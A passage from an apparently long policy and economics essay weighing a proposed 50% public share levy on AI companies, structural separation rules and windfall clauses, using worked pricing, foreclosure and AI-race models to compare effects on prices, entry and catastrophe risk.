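The same rule applies whenever a company issues shares later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has paid the levy, so the fund and the private shareholders each hold $50 billion. It then sells new shares to raise $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the matching shares it must issue keep the fund's stake at half, or $55 billion. The new investors will not pay $10 billion unless they get shares worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The company can still gain if it invests the money well, but it has a strong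 reason to borrow instead.

The levy also covers shares issued to employees, including options granted before the law but exercised afterwards. This matters for AI companies that rely on stock to pay their researchers. The sponsors describe the levy as a one-time tax, but it applies again whenever a company issues new shares.

The bill tries to prevent avoidance in several ways. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%. Large buyers of AI products and services would have to report their purchases to the tax authorities. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, unless it had a substantial business in the new country.

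### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. Apart from the chair and vice-chair, one member would represent labour, one would represent public safety or national security, and the others would each need experience in managing large funds, in AI or in privacy. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for one in the two years before their appointment or the five years after leaving.

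Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House would write three. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write all seven, though the sponsors call the lists bipartisan. For five of the seats, the leaders would have to consult the minority party's senior committee member, who would have no veto. The minority's main protection is that no more than four commissioners may belong to one party.

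The commission would also place representatives on each company's board, as many as the commission's shares allowed. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so went against the company's financial interest, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill does not rank these goals, so a representative could justify almost any vote by pointing to one of them.

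With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. It could also pass a proposal unless every other shareholder voted against it. Shareholders in large companies almost never all vote the same way, so the commission would usually win.

### What the fund could pay

The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion at mid-2026 valuations, and suggests a 5% annual dividend could start with payments of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which does come to a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But those payments would use the entire dividend, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists as uses for the money.

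Congress would also have to approve each payment. The bill "authorizes" an annual appropriation of 5% of the fund's average value, minus its running costs. In American budgeting, an authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to pass a separate law to release the money and decide how much to send out as cheques, and a future Congress could decline to do so.

The fund would own shares, and the bill bars any payout that would require selling them. Unless the commission chose to sell, the cash for payouts would have to come from company dividends, half of which would go to other shareholders. For the fund to collect $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year, more than twice NVIDIA's current annual rate of operating income. A $1,000 payment is therefore unlikely for some years unless the commission sells shares, which would shrink the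 fund and reduce its votes.

Even the full $350 billion would fall far short of replacing workers' wages if AI caused mass unemployment, though it would be a useful supplement. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the fund could cover about 3% of that.

The sponsors add that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the fund would own half the shares and so bear half the losses, which could reduce payments that people had come to rely on.

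### The separation rule in section 4

Section 4 of the bill requires structural separation between AI and non-AI businesses, whereas other bills would split cloud companies from model companies. Companies would have 90 days to comply, compared with twelve months in Ramzanali's cloud bill.

The new AI company could not run or finance any other kind of business, or share joint ventures, directors or officers with a company outside AI. But it could own every layer of AI. Google, for example, would have to separate Gemini from advertising, while Gemini could stay with the chips and data centres that run it. The incentive for foreclosure between those layers would remain. The rule would not have helped Windsurf either, because Anthropic could still have owned both its models and Claude Code.

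The split is meant to ensure that the levy gives the public half of the AI business only. Without it, a 50% levy on Amazon would also make the government half-owner of a supermarket chain and an online shop.

Separating AI businesses from non-AI businesses would be difficult. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if it uses more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need, even if some of its customers only host websites. AWS might therefore have to divide itself building by building. The bill also forbids any entity with a non-AI business to "hold" an AI company. If that means owning any shares, insurance companies and banks could not invest in AI companies. The drafters probably meant to forbid only control, but they did not specify this in the bill.

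The bill is also inconsistent about when the tax starts. One provision delays it until the separation is complete. The next starts it at completion or at the 90-day deadline, whichever comes first. Presumably the deadline is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by separating slowly, but a company would have a good argument that it owed nothing until it had finished.

### Profits or shares

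The choice between taxing profits and taking shares matters most for a company like Anthropic. It had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). But its closing share price on 19 November, its first day of trading, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

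A profit-based clause would collect nothing from that quarter. Under the illustrative brackets, Anthropic would owe nothing until it earned around $120 billion a year. Sanders's levy would immediately take shares worth up to $875 billion, although their price would probably fall once investors expected it.

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's suggested stake | S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, before signing | Yes | No |
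| What the public gets | Cash from very large profits | 5% of the shares | 50% of the shares, and of later issues |
| From Anthropic in November 2026 | Nothing | Shares worth about $88 billion | Shares worth about $875 billion |
| Votes in the company | None | Not settled | Half, plus board seats |
| Who benefits | Possibly people worldwide | Americans | Americans |

O'Keefe and colleagues considered basing the clause on market value, which is harder for a company to disguise than profit, but worried that a company might then owe money in a year when it had earned none. Paying in new shares solves this problem because it requires no cash. They also suggested combining the two approaches by giving a charity bonds that would turn into shares if the company reached windfall profits.

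Whether the policy should take shares or a portion of profits depends on which inequality it is meant to address. Anthropic's shareholders are already much richer, and a profit-based clause does nothing about that until the profits arrive. But the share price is a forecast of future profits, and if it proves too high, the fund will own half of a disappointing company, while a profit-based clause will have collected only from real gains.

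### Objections to public ownership

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* offers a more detailed criticism, arguing that government directors would pursue political goals and that other directors might go along for fear of retaliation. Companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Businesses choosing an AI product might start to ask which supplier has the best relationship with the White House.

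Lutnick's calls for Intel suggest this worry is realistic, but the administration controls the Intel stake directly. Sanders's commission would have fixed terms, a limit on members from one party, and a requirement to publish its votes at least quarterly. The White House has announced no comparable safeguards for voluntary stakes. The American Action Forum criticises both plans in similar terms, but the voluntary version looks worse on this point, even though it involves a much smaller share of each company. Under either plan, the government would still have a conflict of interest because it would both own stakes in AI companies and regulate them.

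The forum's other main objection is to common ownership, in which one investor owns shares in competing companies. Suppose Anthropic cuts its prices and gains $10 billion in value, while OpenAI loses $12 billion and customers keep the difference. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders benefit, but a fund that owns half of both companies gains $5 billion and loses $6 billion, so it would have preferred no price cut.

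The forum overstates the law when it describes common ownership as generally illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which it cites, bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. It does not bar one investor from owning shares in both, as large index funds routinely do. The bill would still create an unusually strong version of the problem, since no index fund owns half of every major AI company and has a legal duty to promote a policy agenda in all of them.

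To address this, the bill would ban any use of the fund's votes in two or more competitors that coordinates how they compete, or has that effect. The forum doubts anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals, and the provision itself contains no penalty.

If courts enforced the ban strictly, though, it might prevent one of the most useful things the commission could do. Suppose the commission voted at both OpenAI and Anthropic for three more months of safety testing before each release. That would serve public safety, one of its official goals, but it would also delay competing products and so arguably coordinate how the companies compete. A fund that owned half of every leading developer would be in an unusually good position to slow a race between them, but the bill might not allow it. An explicit exception for safety measures would fix this, but the bill does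 not have one.

The levy might not survive the constitutional challenge that the Congressional Research Service considers possible. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but ordinary taxes do not count as takings. This is probably why the bill puts the transfer in the tax code and calls it an excise tax on AI "activity". Opponents can reply that the tax is really a seizure, because a company can pay it only by giving the government half of its shares. A voluntary stake would avoid that argument, because the company would be giving up its shares by choice.

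## What economic models predict for prices and entry

Taking a share of an AI company's profits does not change how it sets prices, at least in the short run. Splitting the company does, and prices can then rise or fall. Economists have debated this for decades.

### One monopolist or two

Suppose a company owns the only good AI model and the only application that runs on it. It sells subscriptions to the application, each of which costs it 20 in computing. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of subscriptions sold, so the company must lower its price for all customers to sell more. Its profit, (100 − Q − 20) × Q, is highest at Q = 40, so it charges 60 and earns 1,600. Most of its customers would have paid more than 60. The total difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, called consumer surplus, is 800.

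If a law splits the company into a model business and an application business, the model business charges a wholesale price, w, for each subscription. The application business treats w as its cost, adds its own margin and sells (100 − w)/2 subscriptions. Knowing this, the model business does best by charging 60. The application business then charges 80 and sells only 20 subscriptions. The model business earns 800, the application business earns 400, and consumer surplus falls to 200. This double mark-up hurts the companies as well as their customers, because each company sets its margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result.

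A 50% levy on the integrated company's profit does not change the subscription price. The quantity that maximizes the whole profit also maximizes half of it, so the company still sells 40 subscriptions at 60. The levy moves 800 from shareholders to the public.

| | Price | Subscriptions | Companies' profit | Public revenue | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated company | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 | 2,400 |
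| Two separate monopolists | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 0 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Integrated company with a 50% levy | 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 2,400 |

Redistribution does much better than separation in this example, but the example assumes a monopolist on each side of the split, which is rare in the AI industry. If ten equally good applications competed for customers, the model business would still charge 60 wholesale, but the final price would be about 64 instead of 80. The application layer is crowded, so separating it from models would probably add only a small second margin.

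Separating models from the cloud might not add much to prices either. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revised version of their earlier paper, cites observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The risk of higher prices is greater if chips are separated from cloud computing. Google avoids paying a margin like NVIDIA's by designing its own chips, and a rule that took away its chip business could add such a margin to its costs. The main American proposals would not separate chips from cloud computing.

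### When a split helps

Suppose an outside developer builds a better application, for which every customer would pay 30 more, so demand for it is P = 130 − Q. The model's owner can sell the developer access to the model and withdraw its own application, or refuse and continue as before.

If the owner charges a simple price per subscription, it can earn at most 1,512.5 from access, by charging 75. The developer then sells 27.5 subscriptions at 102.5. The owner already earns 1,600 from its own weaker product, so it refuses access. This is foreclosure, and it doesn't require any ill will toward the developer.

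A separated model business has no application to protect, so it sells access to its model. Total surplus, meaning all profits plus consumer surplus, rises from 2,400 to about 2,647. But consumer surplus falls from 800 to 378, because the double mark-up applies to the better product too. The outside developer gains the most, earning about 756. This result supports separation as a way to help new companies, but not as a way to lower prices.

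### The fixed-fee reply

Lawyers and economists of the Chicago School, such as Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that an owner like this has no reason to exclude anyone. There is only one final market, so there is only one monopoly profit, and the owner can collect all of it by charging for access in the right way.

In the example, the owner should sell access at its cost of 20 per subscription and charge a fixed fee on top. Because the developer then faces the true cost of access, it sells 55 subscriptions at 75 each and earns 3,025 before paying the fee. Any fee between 1,600 and 3,025 leaves both sides better off than exclusion would. Consumer surplus rises to 1,512.5, nearly double its level under exclusion. An owner that can charge this way wants better applications on its model, whoever makes them, because it can share in the profit through the fee.

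An owner may be able to get the same result without a fee. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes a seller that keeps its own inferior product on the market to hold down the newcomer's price. Here the owner would offer its own application at 45 and access at 75. The developer could not charge more than 75 without losing its customers, so the owner would collect the full 3,025.

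Fixed fees weaken the case against separation just as much. After a split, the model business could sell access at 20 plus a fee of up to 1,600, and the final price would stay at 60. The double mark-up and the simplest kind of foreclosure both depend on charging per unit. For this reason, Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, let companies use any contract, so avoiding the double mark-up is not a reason to merge in their model.

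Developers usually pay a per-unit price for access to an AI model, based on how much text it processes, though discounts for large customers work a little like a fixed fee. Ramzanali's proposed ban on volume discounts would protect small cloud customers, but it would also push cloud providers towards per-unit pricing, which makes a double mark-up most likely. However, Rey and Tirole point out that a large enough fixed fee can turn a competitive market into one with room for only one buyer.

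### Why an owner might exclude rivals anyway

One answer to the Chicago School is that the owner may be unable to keep its promises. With the original demand, P = 100 − Q, suppose a model business sells to two equally good applications and owns neither. To earn the full 1,600, it should let each application sell 20 subscriptions and charge each application 1,200, its entire revenue at a price of 60.

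Once the first application has signed, though, the model business can earn more by secretly selling 30 subscriptions to the second. The final price falls to 50, but the second application's sales are worth 900 after costs instead of 800. The first application has paid 1,200 for subscriptions that bring in only 1,000. Expecting this, it never agrees to pay 1,200. The only deals that hold are ones neither side would secretly want to change. Under those deals, each application sells about 26.7 subscriptions, the price is about 46.7, and the model business earns about 1,422. The problem gets worse with more buyers. With nine applications, the price falls to 28 and the model business earns only 576.

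Hart and Tirole show that the owner can solve its problem by buying one of the applications. Each subscription sold through the rival application would then lower the price the owner's application gets, so the owner sells 40 through its own application and shuts out the rival. The price goes back up to 60, and consumer surplus falls from about 1,422 to 800. In this version, separation clearly helps customers because it prevents the owner from keeping prices high.

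An exclusive contract with one application would have much the same effect. Hart and Tirole doubt that such contracts are a perfect substitute, since the favoured buyer may not be able to see what else the seller ships, and courts have often been hostile to them. But an exclusive cloud deal like the one Microsoft had with OpenAI is fairly easy to check. A separation rule that allowed exclusive deals could leave customers paying 60 even after a split.

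The argument depends on secrecy. If the two applications could see each other's contracts, the model business could not cheat, and it would earn the full 1,600 without owning either application. Rey and Tirole therefore conclude that a rule requiring equal terms for all buyers can restore the monopoly price. In the example, the model business could offer everyone access at 40 per subscription plus a fee of 400. Each application would sell 20, the price would be 60, and the model business would earn 1,600. So adding an access rule to a separation, as Ramzanali proposes for the cloud, could cancel some of the gain to customers. Rey and Tirole leave out the other benefits of such rules, and a startup that fears losing its access would surely still want one.

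The theory has some experimental support. In a laboratory study that Rey and Tirole describe, Martin and colleagues (2001) had people play the seller and the two buyers. Output was close to the monopoly level when offers were public or when the seller owned a buyer, and it was often, though not always, higher when offers were secret.

Hart and Tirole also consider suppliers that cannot meet demand. An integrated supplier then sends its scarce output to its own downstream business. The independent buyer may leave the market, and the other supplier, having lost a customer, may leave too. This version is the closest to AI today, since developers compete for limited compute. It may also fit the Windsurf case, since a supplier can face a real shortage and also have a motive to favour its own product.

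They are cautious about policy because the same mergers can encourage useful investment. A supplier may not build specialised capacity if its only customer can later force the price down, and common ownership removes that worry. They suggest being suspicious mainly of mergers between companies that are large or efficient and have done a lot of business with outsiders. By that test, Google and Amazon, which rent chips to rival developers, deserve much more attention than Meta, which builds data centres mostly for itself. This difference is a better reason for the private-cloud exemption in Ramzanali's bill than the administrative one he gives.

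### Keeping out tomorrow's rivals

An owner may also accept lower profits now to avoid losing its monopoly later. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, study a monopolist that ties a second product to its main one, so customers have to take both.

Suppose a startup could launch an application this year but could not have its own model ready until next year. The application costs 15 to develop and earns 10 a year, while the model costs 8 and earns 10 next year. If the startup can run its application on another company's model this year, it earns 30 over the two years and spends 23. If that company allows only its own application on its model, the startup must wait until next year to launch both products. It would then spend 23 and earn only 20, so it never enters, and the company's model is protected from competition.

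Waldman has said that this reasoning in some sense formalises the US Justice Department's case against Microsoft over Netscape. The government argued that Microsoft targeted Netscape's web browser because it threatened Windows.

Choi and Stefanadis (2001) make a related argument that depends on the risk of failure. Suppose a startup has an even chance of success with its model and an independent even chance with its application. If the owner ties its own two products together, the startup earns nothing unless both projects succeed, which has a one in four chance, so some startups that would have tried will not.

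These arguments hold only under certain conditions. Rey and Tirole note that the owner gains nothing by tying if the startup would launch the application anyway, and that the main product must be slow to copy. The second condition is a problem when applying the theory to AI models, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. A startup that loses access to a closed model can download a slightly weaker one and keep earning. The theory fits chips and cloud capacity better, because a startup can't replace them by downloading a substitute.

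Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, makes a broader version of this objection. He writes that scholars now accept such theories only in particular circumstances, and that AI developers usually deal with several cloud companies, so it is hard for any one of them to shut a developer out. This is convincing as long as the clouds have spare capacity, but in a shortage, having several suppliers doesn't help a developer much if they all serve their own models first.

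### Does the frontier tend towards monopoly?

All of these examples assume a monopolist. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to be close to a monopoly. They note that a single producer would be best if only cost mattered, but it would have a great deal of market power.

They therefore recommend that competition authorities keep the market contestable, meaning open enough to newcomers that even a dominant company has to worry about losing its place. Authorities would watch for exclusive cloud deals, privileged early access to models, prices set below cost to drive out rivals, and purchases of promising startups. At the same time, they recommend that regulators treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy, reliability and equal access.

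Vipra and Korinek are less keen on price caps because a regulator would have to know costs that change very quickly. They treat breakups by function as a last resort. One example would stop investors in frontier developers from also investing in compute or search, which goes further than most of the separation bills.

Korinek and Vipra's prediction of intense competition behind the frontier has held up well, but their prediction of a single leader has not. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Since then, no company has looked like a permanent monopolist.

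A close follower can greatly reduce the price a leader charges. In the earlier example of the integrated company with demand of P = 100 − Q, if customers can buy a rival product at its cost of 20 and value it at 10 less than the leader's, the leader can't charge more than 30. At that price it sells 70 subscriptions and earns 700, while consumer surplus rises to 2,450, about three times its level under monopoly. In this simple setting, a close follower benefits customers more than a separation or a levy does.

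But the leader also has to pay for training. If its model cost 1,000 to train, it would make money as a monopolist and lose money if it had a close follower. Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could develop as online platforms did, where companies lost money for years, most of them gave up, and the survivors raised prices. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it or training costs would grow faster.

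Korinek and Vipra also worry that a lead could compound, because a developer can use its better models to build the next generation sooner. The short gap between public models doesn't rule this out, since a growing lead would appear first in unreleased models. For now, the evidence supports their advice to keep the market contestable more than it supports regulating developers' prices as if they were utilities. That would change if the gap began to widen.

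### Innovation, influence and safety

The examples assume the products already exist, so they don't show whether anyone would invest in making them. Suppose the model that earns 1,600 costs 1,000 to train. A 50% levy on what remains after training costs leaves the company a profit of 300, so it trains the model. The same levy on the full 1,600 leaves the company 800, which is less than the training cost, so it doesn't.

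Sanders's levy would have the harsher effect whenever a company sold new shares to pay for training, because it would then owe the fund matching shares. Young developers depend heavily on selling shares, so the prediction that prices would not change is probably too optimistic for them.

The fixed-fee reply has a similar weakness. If the owner's fee takes the whole 3,025, the outside developer can't recover the cost of writing the application, so a sensible developer won't start. Under separation with per-unit prices, the same developer earns about 756 and would spend up to that much on writing it. However, Rey and Tirole describe work by Farrell and Katz (2000) in which an integrated owner has an extra reason to improve its own application, because a better one sells more of the underlying product. Independent developers then invest less. The overall effect on innovation is ambiguous, and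 I don't see how to settle it without evidence from real industries.

The economic models also leave out political influence. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models instead of the ones that build them. In the worked example, the levy leaves one company with 800 to spend on such lobbying. The split leaves two companies with 1,200 between them, but they disagree about the wholesale price and may lobby against each other. A demand curve doesn't show which outcome gives the industry more power over its regulators.

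Safety concerns can reverse the ranking. Vipra and Korinek note that a monopolist's smaller output may be a good thing if models harm people other than their customers. If each subscription did harm worth 60 to outsiders, the ideal price would be 80, which is what the two separate monopolists charge. But a high price is a poor way to deal with the gravest dangers of AI, which depend more on what the strongest models can do and how well their developers have tested them than on how many subscriptions are sold. Korinek and Vipra accept that, if the risks become serious enough, governments may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market to keep people safe.

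## What models of an AI race predict

In the pricing examples, a close rival helps customers by forcing the leader to charge less. But if the product is dangerous, the same rival may push the leader to skip safety tests, which could harm people who bought nothing from either company. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of such races. They matter for both policies because separation can change the number of racers and redistribution can change what the winner gets.

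### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works.

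A winner whose AI works safely gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If there is no disaster, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the winner. A loser with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and for a loser with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

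With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams choose 0.25, which raises the chance to 75%. A team with more rivals is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster, but it gains just as much from moving ahead. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and four teams have a 50% chance of disaster.

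In this model, disaster is more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up can't gain by overtaking. This level equals the leader's lead divided by e. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to zero to catch up. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster with two teams rises from 50% to 67%.

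Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, adding teams makes the race safer. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

### What the newer models add

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of thinking tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the danger rises. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University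 of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race quantitatively. The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research.

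| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule binding all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how much the prize depends on speed so that three labs choose to spend half their compute on research. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no value for the importance of speed makes labs spend half their compute on research. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

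One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule would. If a single lab slows to the pace the rule would set, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Any common rule would need to get past antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster can restrain a race without such a rule. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it can't. If a rival's AI would be just as dangerous, a company faces the same risk whether it deploys first or lets the rival do so, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing can't last and the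 leader pauses until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible.

The disagreement is about whether a company's restraint can change what its rival does. Tan assumes the rival will advance regardless, which fits the last weeks before a decisive release better than the years before it.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If companies hide their strongest models for a while, pacing becomes harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond, so knowing the race is close only tempts teams to cut corners. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes effects in both directions. A company that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability, while one that learns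 it is far behind may give up.

In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily than those who were ahead. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it is a reason to doubt that weakening a company will make it more careful.

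### What a levy does to the race

Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize worth $100, and each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending on the race. If total spending is X and one company spends x, its next dollar adds 100(X − x)/X² dollars to its expected winnings. Each company stops spending when this gain falls to one dollar, so total spending is 100(n − 1)/n dollars. Two companies therefore spend a total of $50, and four spend $75.

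| | Two companies | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | 50 | 75 |
| Levy on half the gross prize | 25 | 37.5 |
| Levy on half of net profit, with full deduction of costs and losses | 50 | 75 |
| Public owns half, and companies pay for the race by selling new shares | 25 | 37.5 |

A 50% levy on the gross prize halves spending because companies still pay all their costs but keep only half the prize. A 50% levy on net profit doesn't change spending, because the government also bears half the costs, including those of the companies that lose. Real profit taxes usually fall between these two cases, since governments rarely give failed companies a tax refund for their losses.

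Sanders's levy could leave a company's incentive to race unchanged or weaken it, depending on how the company funds the race. If it pays out of earnings, the public fund bears half the cost and collects half the prize, so private shareholders have the same reason to race as before. If it sells new shares, it also owes matching shares to the fund, which doubles the cost of outside money to existing shareholders relative to what they stand to win.

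If one of two companies can use its own earnings and the other has to sell shares, total spending falls from 50 to about 33, but the company with earnings wins two times out of three. A levy meant to reduce concentrated power would therefore help whichever company was already profitable. The bill's separation rule would reduce this advantage for Google by cutting Gemini off from advertising profits. A company without earnings could also borrow instead of selling shares, if lenders were willing.

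In Gan's model, a levy's effect on the race depends on which gains it takes. Each lab that survives the takeoff keeps some ordinary value, and the winner also gets a prize three times as large. If the prize were only equal to the ordinary value, three labs would spend 8% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A levy that took half of both would leave the race unchanged, because winning would be worth just as much relative to losing. By this reasoning, a windfall clause that applies only to enormous profits should slow a race more than a flat levy on every company.

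### A windfall clause as a safety measure

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether it would also make the race safer. They use the model from *Racing to the Precipice* but let companies promise to donate a share of the prize. They also add "donation enmity", which measures how much companies dislike the money going to good causes. At an enmity of 0.4, a donated prize is worth 60% as much to a company as one it keeps.

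Donations narrow the gap between winning and losing because the losers value them too. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level without a clause is 0.4. If companies promise to donate half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, the effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.64. If they promise 71%, the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, even though it gives most of the prize away, because the AI is certain to work.

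This result depends heavily on donation enmity. If companies place no value on the donations, effective enmity stays the same no matter how much of the prize they promise, unless they promise all of it. The leader's safety level also stays at 0.4, because the clause reduces its reason to avoid a disaster as much as its reason to win. Researchers who joined a lab to benefit humanity may value the donations highly, but pension funds that own shares in the company probably will not.

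Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing a clause. In their main example, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both agree to give away the entire prize if donation enmity were no more than about 0.4. With more rivals, they would accept a higher donation enmity, because the race without a clause would be more dangerous. Once everyone knows who is ahead, there is a clause that would benefit every company as long as donation enmity is at most 0.5 and the leader isn't already completely safe. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would refuse, because it would only lose money by signing.

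Bova and colleagues conclude from this that companies that sign early would rarely want to leave later. But a company that wants to stay might still not pay when the time comes, and one powerful enough to earn a windfall might also be powerful enough to obstruct a court.

The clause may also drive investors away from the companies that sign it. Investors would expect higher returns from rivals that hadn't promised to give anything away, so the most public-spirited developers could end up short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying donations in shares, with newer investors holding preferred shares that had a stronger claim on windfall profits. That would protect new investors but make the clause easy to evade. A company could sell exempt shares year after year and use some of the money to buy back the old ones, until the clause covered almost nothing.

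Bova and colleagues have a simpler answer. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so investors can't switch to a rival that hasn't signed. But a single refusal would keep the clause from taking effect.

### If the prize is power

All of these levies take money, and some racers may want something else. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, of which 40 is profit and 60 is influence over governments. A levy that takes half the gross profit reduces the prize to 80, and spending falls from 50 to 40, rather than to the 25 it would reach if the whole prize were profit. The levy would have no effect if the prize were entirely influence. Taking votes and board seats would work better than taking money from such racers, because it would reduce the control that a founder gets by winning.

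Tan assumes an extreme prize of this kind, in which the first to build AGI gains lasting military and economic dominance. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two racers 100. A racer will deploy first once the prize is worth 20, whereas someone who counted both racers' losses would wait until it was worth 220.

Tan shows that sharing the prize with the loser can close this gap, and cites the Windfall Clause as a way to do it. In the example, the loser would have to get about 45% of the prize. But the Windfall Clause gives money to good causes and a public fund gives it to citizens, so the loser gets almost nothing from either. A levy that goes to the public would have to take about 91% of the prize to have the same effect. Paying the loser works twice as well because it makes losing more bearable as well as making winning less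 attractive. But it also rewards a company for coming second, which voters would probably hate.

Some companies race because they believe they are more responsible than their rivals. If a company thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%, the smallest prize for which it will deploy falls from 20 to 10. The more dangerous such a company thinks AI is, the more eager it becomes to deploy first. Taxing its profits won't change its belief that its rival is less safe.

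### Would separation add racers?

A horizontal breakup of the leading developers would add competitors to the race. Vertical separation would not do so directly, since Gemini would still have one developer after the split. Its effect depends on whether it makes entry easier or harder for newcomers.

In the contest, each of n equal companies expects to gain 100/n² after paying for the race, which is 6.25 with four companies and 4 with five. If joining costs another 5, a fifth company stays out. Fair access to compute might reduce that cost to 3.5, in which case a fifth company would join and total spending would rise from 75 to 80. But if developers lost their main investors and the cost rose to 7, only three companies would remain and total spending would fall to 67.

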